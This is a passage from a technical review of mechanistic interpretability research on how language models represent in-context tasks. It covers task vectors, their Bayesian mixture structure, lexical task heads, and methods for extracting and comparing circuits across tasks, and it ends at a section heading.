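Subtracting the overall average, or centring, removes what all the tasks share, which can otherwise hide their differences. Suppose every activation has a 10 in its first position because every prompt ends in an arrow, while one task puts 1 in the second position and another puts −1. The raw averages, (10, 1) and (10, −1), look nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.98. After centring they are (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1. However, centring also makes each cosine in the table depend on which other tasks are included. If there are only two tasks, their centred vectors always point in opposite directions, and if there are three equally distinct tasks, each pair has a cosine of −0.5.

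The definition is only useful if the activations have a suitable structure, which Yan and colleagues break down into four properties:

- **P0, stability.** After a long context, the task and the current token determine the activation almost completely. Other details of the context no longer matter.
- **P1, decoupling.** The task and the token contribute separately, so hₜ ≈ average + θ for the task + ν for the token, where ν is a vector that depends only on the token.
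- **P2, interpolation.** After a short context, when the task is still uncertain, the activation contains a weighted mixture of task vectors. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.
- **P3, Bayesian weights.** Each weight is approximately the probability of that task, given the tokens so far.

P3 implies P2, and it also implies P1 once the context is long enough to identify the task. P1 in turn implies P0.

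### Mixing tasks by their probability

A model trained on tosses of two coins is the simplest case. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%, and both are equally common in training. The model reads heads, heads, tails. The probability of this sequence is

with coin A: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128

with coin B: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032

By Bayes' rule, the probability of coin A is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for coin B. The chance that the next toss is heads is then

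0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

According to P3, the activation at the third toss should be the overall average, plus 0.8θ_A + 0.2θ_B, plus the vector for tails. With only two tasks, centring makes θ_B equal to −θ_A, so the mixture is 0.6θ_A. The mixture would be zero before the first toss and would approach θ_A as the model became certain of coin A.

Yan and colleagues prove that a transformer could get from such a mixture to the right prediction with two more layers. The first works like a lookup table, with one unit for each combination of task and token. For the coins there are four units, each computing

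max(0, weight of its coin + 1 if its token is the current one − 1)

After heads, heads, tails, the two units for heads give 0 and the two for tails give 0.8 and 0.2. Each unit contributes its coin's prediction in proportion to its output, and these contributions add up to the 0.68 above. The second layer puts the result into the form that the model's output step needs. The proof shows that the mixture contains enough information if the vectors meet some independence conditions, but it doesn't show that training leads to this solution.

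### Dice, regression and Markov chains

Yan and colleagues trained small transformers on three kinds of sequence. The first was rolls of biased six-sided dice, with a different bias for each task. The second was linear regression problems, where the task is a hidden set of weights. The third was Markov chains with six symbols, where the task is a table giving the probability of each symbol after each possible previous one. They used three tasks of each kind and estimated each task's vector from 1,024 sequences.

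P0 held well. At the end of the context, the task and the current token left at most 2.5% of the variance unexplained for dice, 7.1% for Markov chains and 8.4% for regression in any layer examined. P1 and P2 held in most layers but not near the output. In the last two layers of the Markov-chain model, 42% and 51% of the variance explained by task and token came from particular combinations of the two, which a simple sum can't represent. This is probably because those layers were already computing the next symbol, which depends on those combinations. The mixture weights also followed the true Bayesian probabilities closely as the context grew.

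The new finding is that the Bayesian probabilities appear as the weights on identifiable vectors. The probabilities themselves are expected, because a model has to track something equivalent to them to predict these sequences well. Yan and colleagues also replaced the weights with random ones while the model ran, and checked whether its predictions moved to match the new mixture. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains and from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice. When they assigned the vectors to the wrong tasks, or rotated them within the same plane, the divergence was between 0.14 and 0.20, so the individual vectors matter as well as the plane they lie in.

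Three tasks is very few, and clean vectors may not form in every small transformer. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes networks whose task vectors remained noisy after training from scratch on synthetic tasks, including linear regression. It also introduces a training method to encourage better vectors.

### When the task is new

A model that only mixes known tasks will fail on a new one. Suppose the model from the coin example sees 100 tosses of a third coin and 60 are heads. Each head multiplies the odds of coin A by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, which makes the odds 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one. The model becomes certain of coin A and predicts heads with probability 0.80. Simple counting would do much better. With a uniform prior over all possible coins, the right formula is

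(heads + 1) / (tosses + 2) = 61 / 102 = 0.60

Yan and colleagues call the first approach Bayesian task retrieval and the second extrapolative task learning, and they find that one model can do both. Three main tasks made up 90% of the training data, and up to 1,024 minor tasks shared the rest. Models trained with few minor tasks behaved as if only the training tasks existed, but those trained with many came to behave as if any task were possible. This change seems to result from how little data each minor task gets rather than from a lack of capacity. It disappeared when the amount of data per task stayed fixed, while wider networks only delayed it.

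The counts for a new task can't all fit among the existing vectors. Three centred task vectors lie in a plane, whereas describing an arbitrary six-sided die takes five numbers. Yan and colleagues prove that accurate predictions must at some point take the activations outside the plane, though the proof doesn't determine in which direction. In the models trained on many minor tasks, activations for new tasks ended up nearly at right angles to the plane. This alone isn't worth much, since almost any two small subspaces of a 128-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. They therefore removed each subspace in turn and measured how much of the benefit of context the model lost:

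| | Remove task vectors: main tasks | Remove task vectors: new tasks | Remove other subspace: main tasks | Remove other subspace: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

A loss of more than 100% means the model did worse than if it had learned nothing from the context. The two subspaces clearly have different functions. Yan and colleagues found the second one by optimising on minor tasks, so it isn't surprising that removing it hurts performance on other unfamiliar tasks. Removing random subspaces of the same size caused a loss of only 2% to 3%, but nobody had optimised those subspaces.

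A new task may therefore have no position among the existing vectors in a map of tasks. Low similarity to every known task would then mean only that the model handles the new task in a different way, and the vectors would predict very little about how well the model performs it.

### Pretrained models and a bracket language

Yan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 12 word tasks from Todd and colleagues, such as antonyms and translation into French. They made unfamiliar versions of these tasks by changing the input word or the answer in an unnatural way. As the number of examples grew, activations for the ordinary tasks moved towards the matching task vector, while those for the altered tasks stayed nearly perpendicular to all the task vectors. The fit for ordinary tasks was best in the middle layers of every model except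 Gemma 3 4B. But these models have far more dimensions than the small ones, so near-perpendicular activations are even weaker evidence here.

Yan and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of statements by one of three personas. As the list grew from 0 to 128 statements, the weight on the correct persona rose from a third to 0.95. Nobody knows the true probabilities here, and any process that gradually became more confident would produce a similar rise. They describe the persona result as qualitative, and all their evidence from pretrained models as observational. The Bayesian account is therefore well supported for small transformers on simple sequences, but only plausible for language models.

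They also built a case in which the definition fails. The hidden "task" was a string of 20 balanced brackets, like a longer version of (()()), and these brackets appeared in order among random digits. In a Markov chain, once the model knows the task, it needs only a few recent tokens to predict well, and P0 to P3 held in versions where up to ten tokens mattered. In the bracket task, the next bracket to be closed may have been opened at any earlier point.

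The model learned to predict these sequences almost perfectly, but P0 failed. At positions that depended on distant brackets, nearly all the variance remained after Yan and colleagues accounted for the string and the last three brackets. Accounting for the number of open brackets still left 58% to 84% of the variance unexplained, so the model wasn't just counting them. Accounting for the full sequence of earlier brackets left only about 3%. A researcher could still average the activations to get a vector, but this model has no stable state for it to represent. Much of ordinary language also depends on distant words, and it is an open question which natural tasks have a compact summary.

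### Tasks that one vector can't carry

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted vector acts like a single worked example, blended from all the examples in the original prompt. On Llama 13B, the vector alone averaged 72.3% accuracy across five groups of tasks, about the same as two real examples (72.9%).

They derive a limit from this in a simplified transformer with linear attention. There, one example with input x and output y lets the model learn only a rank-one mapping, which turns every input into a multiple of one fixed vector. Such a mapping W can't work in both directions. If Wx = y and Wy = x, then x and y are both multiples of that fixed vector, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W again gives

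x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x

and c must be 1 or −1. The mapping can therefore copy its input or reverse its sign, but it can't swap two unrelated things.

Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama 7B with prompts that mixed both directions, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". The first number in each cell is accuracy with ten examples and the second is accuracy with the vector:

| Task | Forwards | Backwards | Mixed |
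|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |
| English to French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |

The letter task gives the clearest result, because the model does it perfectly with examples. With the vector instead, it outputs the right letter but not reliably in the right case. Copying (0.98) and antonyms (0.73, against 0.83 with examples) still work with the vector, as the theory predicts if opposites have roughly opposite vectors.

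The failure looks real, but the explanation can't be literally true of Llama. A rank-one mapping would only produce multiples of a single output, so it couldn't capitalise 26 different letters either, yet the vector does this 91% of the time. Llama must already have the mapping in its parameters, with the vector selecting it. The Bayesian account might then explain the failure as well. If Llama has learned "to upper case" and "to lower case" as two tasks, a mixed prompt makes both equally likely, and an even mixture of them would get the case right about half the time.

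Dong and colleagues also inserted a separate vector at every arrow in a prompt with examples. On the two-way tasks, this raised accuracy with four examples only slightly, from 70.4% to 72.5%.

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, extracted vectors from GPT-J and Qwen3 4B for two tasks on sentences like "I do not call customer service often": finding the negating word and identifying its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. (*Anything* also normally has to fall within the scope of the *not* that permits it.) On sentences that each model got right with ten examples, the vectors reached 80% to 90% accuracy at finding the word but only 0% to 50% at identifying scope. Scope accuracy also varied depending on whether the model had to copy out the affected words, put brackets around them or name the last one.

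Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that a vector may not easily convey that the answer has several words, or that the models may not have learned scope from the examples. Success on the first task may not mean that the vector stands for finding the negating word. That word was always *not*, *no* or *n't*, so a vector could score well just by making *not* more likely. The models' accuracy with ten examples, 62% and 64%, was no better than a simple baseline's 65%.

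### Where to take the vector from

In Yanaka and Yamamoto's experiments, function vectors worked best in middle layers and residual-stream task vectors in later ones. They point out that replacing an activation late in the model can overwrite earlier results, while adding a vector there can't correct them. But a late activation may also contain the answer to the query it came from, which would make later layers look more effective than they are. This is a particular risk when the answer is nearly always the same, as with *not*. Dummy queries don't solve the problem if their answer is also *not*.

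Other groups have extracted vectors from MLP blocks or by optimisation, and Yan and colleagues note that the different definitions have sometimes given contradictory results. They find that when P1 holds, several ways of estimating the vectors give the same answer. In their small models this is true at middle depth, so the disagreements may come partly from layers or tasks where the simple structure does not hold.

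Accuracy is a weak way to choose between methods, because two vectors can produce the same top answer while changing the other probabilities very differently. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) instead measures how far the model's answer probabilities with the vector are from those it gives with examples in the prompt. In a comparison of four existing methods on four text-classification datasets, smaller gaps went with higher accuracy, and most correlations had a magnitude above 0.6.

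They then designed a method to reduce this gap, and it beat the existing methods by 9.2% on average across eight datasets and five models. It learns a matrix that estimates, from the model's activation on a query, how the examples would have changed that activation. The vector it adds therefore differs for each query. This makes it a better substitute for examples, but it means there is no single vector per task to compare when mapping tasks.

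## Why one prompt works and another fails

Even a method that gives one vector per task may give a different vector when the prompt presents the task differently. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used several prompts to ask Llama 3.1 8B for the antonyms of the same words. Some prompts gave worked examples ("narrow: wide; avoid: confront; push:") and others gave an instruction ("The antonym of push is"). Accuracy differed by up to a factor of four between prompts. The model can evidently produce many of the antonyms it fails to give, so something about the prompt must prevent it from doing so.

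Differences in a model's performance between prompts are called prompt sensitivity, and some of them come from the scoring method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. However, overall accuracy can stay stable while answers to individual questions change. Human annotators checked the answers to 300 questions, and their verdict was the same under all 12 templates for only 73% of the questions.

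Scoring may well contribute to the antonym result too. Yang and colleagues treat the next token as the model's answer, so a reply that began "The antonym of push is" would presumably count as wrong. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that many sensitivity studies use underspecified prompts. One of Yang and colleagues' prompts for naming a national park's country is just "Country?" and the park's name. However, the antonym instructions all name the task, so vagueness is less likely to explain that result.

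### Two ways to look for shared heads

The model may use different components for examples and instructions. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* by extending function vectors to instructions. The original method depends on shuffling the answers in the examples. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues replaced it with text that doesn't describe the task: strings of tokens about as probable as the instruction, snippets of Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks.

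One study ranked attention heads over about 50 tasks and kept the top 20 for prompts with instructions and the top 20 for prompts with examples. Vectors built from the instruction heads raised accuracy on queries with no instruction or examples from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The two sets of heads had only 4 in common in Llama 3.1 8B and 7 in Llama 3.2 3B.

The overlap is small but above chance, since two random lists of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 heads on average. The cut-off at 20 may also understate the overlap. In these models, the top example heads had, on average, two to five times the effect of the top instruction heads. Davidson and colleagues take this as a sign that the model infers tasks from instructions more diffusely, in which case 20 heads would capture less of the process. They also say they can't rule out a common representation.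 But Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method, which learns how far to open or close each head. They found that Llama 3 models rely on separable mechanisms for following instructions and learning from examples.

Yang and colleagues looked for heads whose output names the task. They converted each head's output at the last token into scores for words and then applied three rules:

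1. Each task has a list of words that describe it, chosen in advance, such as *opposite* and *reverse* for antonyms.
2. A head counts for a given prompt if at least one of its ten highest-scoring tokens is on the list.
3. It is a lexical task head for a style of prompt if it counts for at least 10% of the prompts in that style.

The experiments used 17 simple tasks and 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, though the main results come from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On prompts that the model answered correctly, examples and instructions shared an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads. For example, one head in layer 16 produces *cities* after both "The capital city of Japan is" and "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". When the task is to name the company that makes a product, the same head produces *companies*.

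The thresholds are low, but a head would rarely meet them by chance. Ten tokens drawn at random from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 would include one of 20 listed words on only about one prompt in 640. Copying is a more serious concern, because a head could take *city* directly from an instruction. The examples don't contain the word, so a head that produces it after both kinds of prompt must be doing more than copying.

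The two findings are compatible because the studies select heads by different criteria. Davidson and colleagues use a single list for all tasks, containing the heads that individually affect the answer most. Yang and colleagues choose a separate set for each task based on what the heads' outputs decode to, and test their effect afterwards. The two methods find mostly different heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the lexical task heads overlap little with the top 20 function-vector heads. The model could therefore use some heads that depend on the style of the prompt and others that don't.

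Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a similar split without relying on word lists. They wrote prompts for seven relations, such as antonyms and singular to plural, in three formats: open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples involving another language, and multiple-choice questions. They ranked attention heads first by their effect on the answer and then by RSA, which here measured whether a head's outputs were more alike for prompts with the same relation, whatever the format. In four Llama and Qwen models, the two top-20 lists shared at most four heads.

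Opiełka and colleagues added up the outputs of the RSA heads to make what they call concept vectors, and compared these with function vectors. They inserted both into Llama 3.1 70B on prompts that mixed antonyms with translation into French. For *salty*, the model's first choice was the start of a French word, at 49%, with *sweet* at 2%. The table shows which token gained most from an antonym vector, depending on the format it came from:

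| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | *sweet*, +56 points | *sweet*, +49 points |
| French examples | start of a French word, +31 points | *sweet*, +54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | *sweet*, +35 points |

This is a single query, but the function vectors clearly carried both the format and the relation. Across tasks, concept vectors were more consistent between formats than function vectors were. However, they usually had smaller effects when the formats matched, and they had hardly any effect on prompts without examples. Nobody has reported whether the concept-vector heads are the same as the lexical task heads.

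In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, function vectors for different relations in the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while those for the same relation in open-ended and multiple-choice formats were nearly perpendicular. A map of tasks made from these vectors would put multiple-choice antonyms closer to multiple-choice synonyms than to open-ended antonyms. Centring the vectors might correct some of this, since the reported cosines include whatever all prompts in a format have in common.

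### Strengthening the shared heads

A head whose output corresponds to the task's name may not influence the answer. To test whether lexical task heads do, Yang and colleagues averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task, multiplied the average by a scaling factor, and inserted it while the model processed a bare query such as "Japan:". Averaging should remove the answer to any particular query and leave the information about the task.

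Accuracy rose, and the effect was similar whether the outputs came from examples or from several differently worded instructions. As a control, Yang and colleagues used the same heads' outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency. These did not have the same effect on the capital-city task, even though the two tasks share some lexical task heads. The effect therefore depends on the information a head carries, not just on how active it is.

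Lexical task heads recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. On tasks where they recovered little, the model must rely mostly on something else. Some of the higher figures may be overestimates. In the musician task, the only possible answers are guitar, piano, violin and trumpet, so an average over many musicians may still favour these four words. One head for that task decodes to *guitar* as well as *instrument*.

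Scaling up a head's output may also make it stronger than any output the model produces itself. Removing the lexical task heads while the model runs a prompt that works would test more directly how much the model normally relies on them. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) did this for function-vector heads in 12 models, and found that performance on prompts with examples depends primarily on those heads, especially in larger models. The lexical task heads may be a secondary route to the same answer, at least when the prompt consists of examples.

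Yang and colleagues tested whether these heads explain the difference between good and bad prompts. Prompts that led to correct answers tended to activate more of the heads, and more strongly. The heads' activity also increased with the number of examples, and in 14 of the 17 tasks it was positively correlated with accuracy. That correlation is weak evidence on its own, because anything that rises with the number of examples will correlate with accuracy if accuracy rises too. Comparing prompts that led to correct and incorrect answers gives somewhat better evidence, but a prompt could also activate these heads more strongly as a side effect of making the task clear in some other way.

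The repair experiment tests causation more directly. Yang and colleagues took prompts that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the lexical task heads' outputs with scaled-up averages from successful prompts. This fixed some of the failures, but far from all. Accuracy on these prompts started at zero, so it could only rise, and any large disturbance might have fixed a few. It would help to know how many correct answers the same change would spoil, or how many failures it would fix if applied to other heads.

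In the second stage of the proposed explanation, *retrieval heads* supply the answer. Yang and colleagues identify them in the same way as lexical task heads, except that one of the top ten tokens must be the correct answer. Earlier studies had found heads that extract several facts about a subject. For example, *Japan* might produce *Tokyo*, *Japanese* and *kimonos*. Yang and colleagues propose that lexical task heads determine which of these facts the retrieval heads produce. As they strengthened the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads produced the right answer and gave it a higher score.

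This fits the two-stage account, but retrieval heads are defined partly by having the right answer in their output, so almost any intervention that made the answer more likely could have the same result. Some lexical task heads also come too late to guide other heads. One that decodes to *French* in the translation task is in the last of the model's 32 layers, so no attention head can use its output, and it may simply make French words more likely.

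### When the wrong task wins

The most detailed case is the task of naming a product's maker. For the Bluesmobile, the car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, the correct answer is *Dodge*, but the model sometimes names the film instead. Yang and colleagues suggest that the signal for the task was too weak, so the model fell back on a strong association with the word.

The model makes a different mistake on the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", answering *America*. The Hwasong-6 is a missile, and North Korea is both its maker and its country, so the second example fits two tasks: naming the maker and naming the country. To see whether the model had begun the wrong task, Yang and colleagues compared prompts containing this example with prompts containing unambiguous ones, such as "Gmail: Google". The ambiguous prompts activated fewer lexical task heads for naming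 the maker, and activated them less strongly, but they activated the heads for naming the country more strongly.

*America* is a real error, since "Siri: Apple" should have ruled out countries. *The Blues Brothers* is also wrong, but measuring accuracy alone tells us little about why each error happened. If Yang and colleagues are right, the model answered *America* because it was doing another task, and *The Blues Brothers* because it wasn't doing any task strongly enough. But their evidence is only correlational, and they call this part of their work exploratory. If competition between tasks causes the *America* error, suppressing the country heads should restore *Dodge*.

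The second example of competing tasks is less convincing. The model receives pairs of numbers and must choose the even one. After "[2, 5] → 2" and "[3, 4] → 4", only the even-number rule fits, and accuracy is 94%. After "[2, 5] → 2" and "[4, 3] → 4", choosing the first number fits equally well, and accuracy falls to 0%. But if the next pair is "[1, 6]", answering 1 is as reasonable as answering 6, so the 0% reflects which rule the model followed rather than a failure.

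The heads for the even-number rule also decode to words like *pair*, *two*, *duo* and *couple*. *Pair* is French for "even", but *duo* and *couple* suggest that these heads may be responding to lists of two numbers. This ambiguity weakens the claim that one can read the task from the decoded words.

### Beyond one-word answers

Nearly all of the 17 tasks have one-word answers, usually a fact or another form of the input. Yang and colleagues therefore tried three tasks that combine two steps, such as naming the capital of the country that a park is in. They found a separate set of heads for each step (here, *country* and *capital*). Strengthening both sets recovered 12% to 50% of performance across the three tasks. The model seems to represent the two steps separately, although these tasks also have one-word answers.

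Another experiment used 164 programming problems in Python and JavaScript. When the model was completing JavaScript, a moderate boost to the heads that decode to *Python* made it write Python 90% of the time. A small boost had no effect, and a very large one made it repeat the word *Python*. Evidently these heads can influence much longer outputs. However, in one printed example, the model wrote the Python code as comments inside the JavaScript function, so it hadn't fully switched languages. Choosing a language is also only a small part of programming, and the experiment doesn't test whether any head represents the problem the code has to solve.

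Other tasks may have no suitable word at all. Yang and colleagues asked three recent language models to write new word lists for the 17 tasks, and found much the same heads with these lists, so the results don't depend heavily on one group's choice of words. But all 17 tasks have obvious names, whereas it is hard to think of a word that a head could produce for the rule that allows *anything* after both *not* and *if*. A search for lexical task heads might find none for this rule even if the model had learned it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss any representation that doesn't correspond to words.

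## Comparing the circuits that tasks use

Researchers find the circuit for a task by working out which components the model depends on, whatever those components represent, so a circuit can include parts that no word describes. They can then compare two tasks by how many components their circuits share, or by whether one circuit can do both tasks.

### How researchers extract a circuit

The search for a circuit starts with a clean prompt and a corrupted one that needs a different answer. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) pair "Compute: 47 + 63 =" with a different sum. For logical expressions, they change one element so that the answer flips between true and false. For multiple-choice questions, they keep the question but reorder the options, which changes the letter of the right answer.

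Kumon and Yanaka used activation patching, which copies one component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the log-probability of the right answer falls a lot, the component belongs in the circuit. This tests each component directly, but it requires a separate run for each one. The largest of Li and Subramani's models has 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, so 1,000 pairs of prompts would take over a million runs.

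Attribution patching is a fast approximation that estimates all the effects together. It uses the gradient of the log-probability with respect to each activation, which gives the effect of a small change in that activation. For each component,

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient

Suppose the activation is (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (1, 3) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.1). The difference is (−1, 2), so the estimated effect is −0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7.

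The estimate goes wrong where a component's effect has levelled off. For example, a score might rise with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stay the same. If the activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the score by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero too. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) addresses this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. With five points, the activation takes the values 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so its average is 0.4 and the estimate becomes −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, which is reasonably close to the true change of −1.

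Relevance patching (RelP) instead multiplies the same difference by a modified gradient, computed as if the attention weights and some other quantities were constants. Both methods give every component a score, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring components, perhaps the top 10%. The size of a circuit is partly the researcher's choice, because the scores don't determine the cutoff.

### Two ways to compare circuits

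The simplest comparison is the Jaccard index, which Rai and colleagues used for variants of a single task. Some overlap arises by chance. If two circuits are each a random 10% of the model, they share about 1% of it and together cover 19%, so the index is 0.01/0.19, or about 0.05. This baseline assumes the method for finding circuits is equally likely to pick any component. A method that favours certain kinds of component will produce more overlap than this, even between unrelated tasks.

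The index also counts a minor connection as much as a vital one. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, therefore also test whether one task's circuit can do another task. Their circuits consist of edges, the connections between components. To run task A on task B's circuit, they give the model a clean prompt for A and leave B's edges alone. On every other edge, they substitute the values from A's corrupted prompt. Only the list of edges comes from B. The score is faithfulness, as in Rai and colleagues' study, with m as the margin by which the model prefers the right answer:

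F(A, B) = (m with B's circuit − m when corrupted) / (m when clean − m when corrupted)

For instance, if m is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one and 1 with B's circuit, the score is 3/6 = 0.5. In their main comparison, Kisako and colleagues divide this by the score that A's own circuit gets. If that is 0.8, the result is 0.5/0.8 ≈ 0.63. When A's own circuit has a very small score, dividing by it can make a poor transfer look good, so they recommend checking the undivided scores as well.

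### Early signs of reuse

In 2024, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that GPT-2 Medium largely reused its circuit for indirect object identification on a task about coloured objects. The two circuits shared 78% of their attention heads, even though one task is about who receives something and the other is about what colour something is. This overlap suggested that models assemble answers from a limited stock of reusable parts. If so, a circuit found for one task would explain part of many others. Later studies found shared circuits for related kinds of sequence and for similar ways of editing a string.

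Li and Subramani point out that these studies don't show why the circuits overlap. The two tasks might use the same algorithm, or the shared components might be necessary for everything the model does. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing largely unrelated tasks.

### Testing for consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani chose six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, copying the colour of an object from a passage, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions. The last three are multiple choice. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each task and model, they found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples by keeping the top 10% of components. The task circuit contains the components that appear in at least half of these circuits.

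They did this for whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and again for MLP neurons, the single numbers an MLP block computes internally. These models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Three measures then describe each task circuit.

Reuse is the share of an individual circuit that belongs to the task circuit, averaged over examples:

reuse = average of (components in both circuits / components in the example's circuit)

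Necessity compares removing the task circuit with removing a random control set of the same size. Removing means setting the outputs to zero, and Li and Subramani measure accuracy on 200 new examples:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

The specificity gap for task A compares the damage from removing its own circuit with the average damage from removing another task's:

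gap = drop on A without A's circuit − average drop on A without another task's circuit

If accuracy on addition falls by 80 points without the addition circuit and by an average of 75 without each of the others, the gap is 5 points. The results were:

| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
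| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent, with much the same components appearing across a task's examples, but they are barely specific to the task. With EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit harms performance almost as much as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits are specific but inconsistent. Removing a task's own neurons does far more harm than removing another task's, but those neurons make up only a few per cent of the ones the method selects for any one example.

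The choice of zero as the replacement value doesn't seem to matter much. When Li and Subramani used average activations instead, the gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and MLP blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons. Circuit size matters more. When they kept only the top 1% of heads and MLP blocks, the addition circuit was specific in most models. The gap for neurons shrank from 29.4 to 18.1 points when they kept 30% of the neurons.

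They also looked for task-specific heads and MLP blocks by dividing each pair of circuits into components that both tasks used and components that only one used. For most tasks, removing the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy without its exclusive components, while the other tasks lost 25% on average.

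Circuits can also be built from sparse autoencoder features, a possible compromise between blocks and neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active features, which are often easier to interpret than neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent, with an average reuse of 17% compared with 9%.

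Indirect object identification illustrates why the finer circuits recur so little. Removing the 256 features shared by at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features greatly reduced the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name vary by example. A circuit built only from the shared features would therefore omit the ones that pick out the name.

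### What this does to a map of tasks

A map of tasks based on the overlap between their circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks would place nearly all tasks close together, even addition and school science. With EAP-IG, the circuits of two different tasks have an average Jaccard index of 0.56, more than ten times the 0.05 expected by chance.

Much of this overlap arises because the method tends to select MLP blocks. Llama 3.2 3B has 672 attention heads and 28 MLP blocks, and the EAP-IG circuit for a typical addition problem contains 42 heads and all 28 blocks. Two circuits of that composition with randomly chosen heads would share the 28 blocks and two or three heads, giving a Jaccard index of 0.28, so 0.05 is far too low a baseline.

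The effect is stronger in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2. Its task circuits have 22 to 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks, of which the model has only 26. Any two sets of 23 blocks out of 26 must share at least 20, which gives an index of at least 0.77. Li and Subramani's circuits for this model share 20 or 21 components on average. This overlap is about as low as it could be given how many MLP blocks the method picked, so it provides almost no information about the tasks.

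The same arithmetic affects reuse. If a method picked 24 of the 26 blocks at random for each example, every block would appear in about 92% of the examples and reuse would be 100%. The high reuse is more convincing in Llama and Qwen, whose circuits include many heads chosen from hundreds. The arithmetic also affects necessity, because Li and Subramani try to give the control set the same mix of heads and blocks as the circuit. When a circuit contains every MLP block, as the addition circuit does in Llama, no MLP blocks are left for the control set.

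The 0.56 is therefore an average over models with very different values. Judging by the circuit sizes that Li and Subramani report, the index is around 0.8 in the two Gemma models and between 0.35 and 0.45 in the other three.

The extraction method is at least as serious a problem. For the same task in the same model, the circuits from EAP-IG and RelP have an average index of only 0.23. By this measure, the two methods' circuits for addition are less alike than one method's circuits for addition and an unrelated task. Two research groups using different methods to draw their maps would be describing largely different sets of components under the same task names. Even if every circuit came from the same method, some of the closeness between tasks on the map would be due to the method.

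Neuron circuits have the opposite problem. Their overlap is near zero for almost every pair of tasks except the two halves of ARC, so the map would show one pair of neighbours and four isolated tasks. Small overlaps can still be meaningful. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit shares an average of only 25 neurons with each of the others, but random sets of the same sizes would share about 9. Dividing each overlap by the overlap expected by chance, with heads and blocks counted separately where both are present, would make either map easier to interpret. But because reuse is low, each row in the neuron map would still represent only the small part of the computation that recurs across examples.

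All of these tasks have short answers, none takes several steps, and the largest model has 4 billion parameters. Li and Subramani acknowledge that a larger model might have room for circuits that are both stable and distinct.

### When a shared part does different jobs

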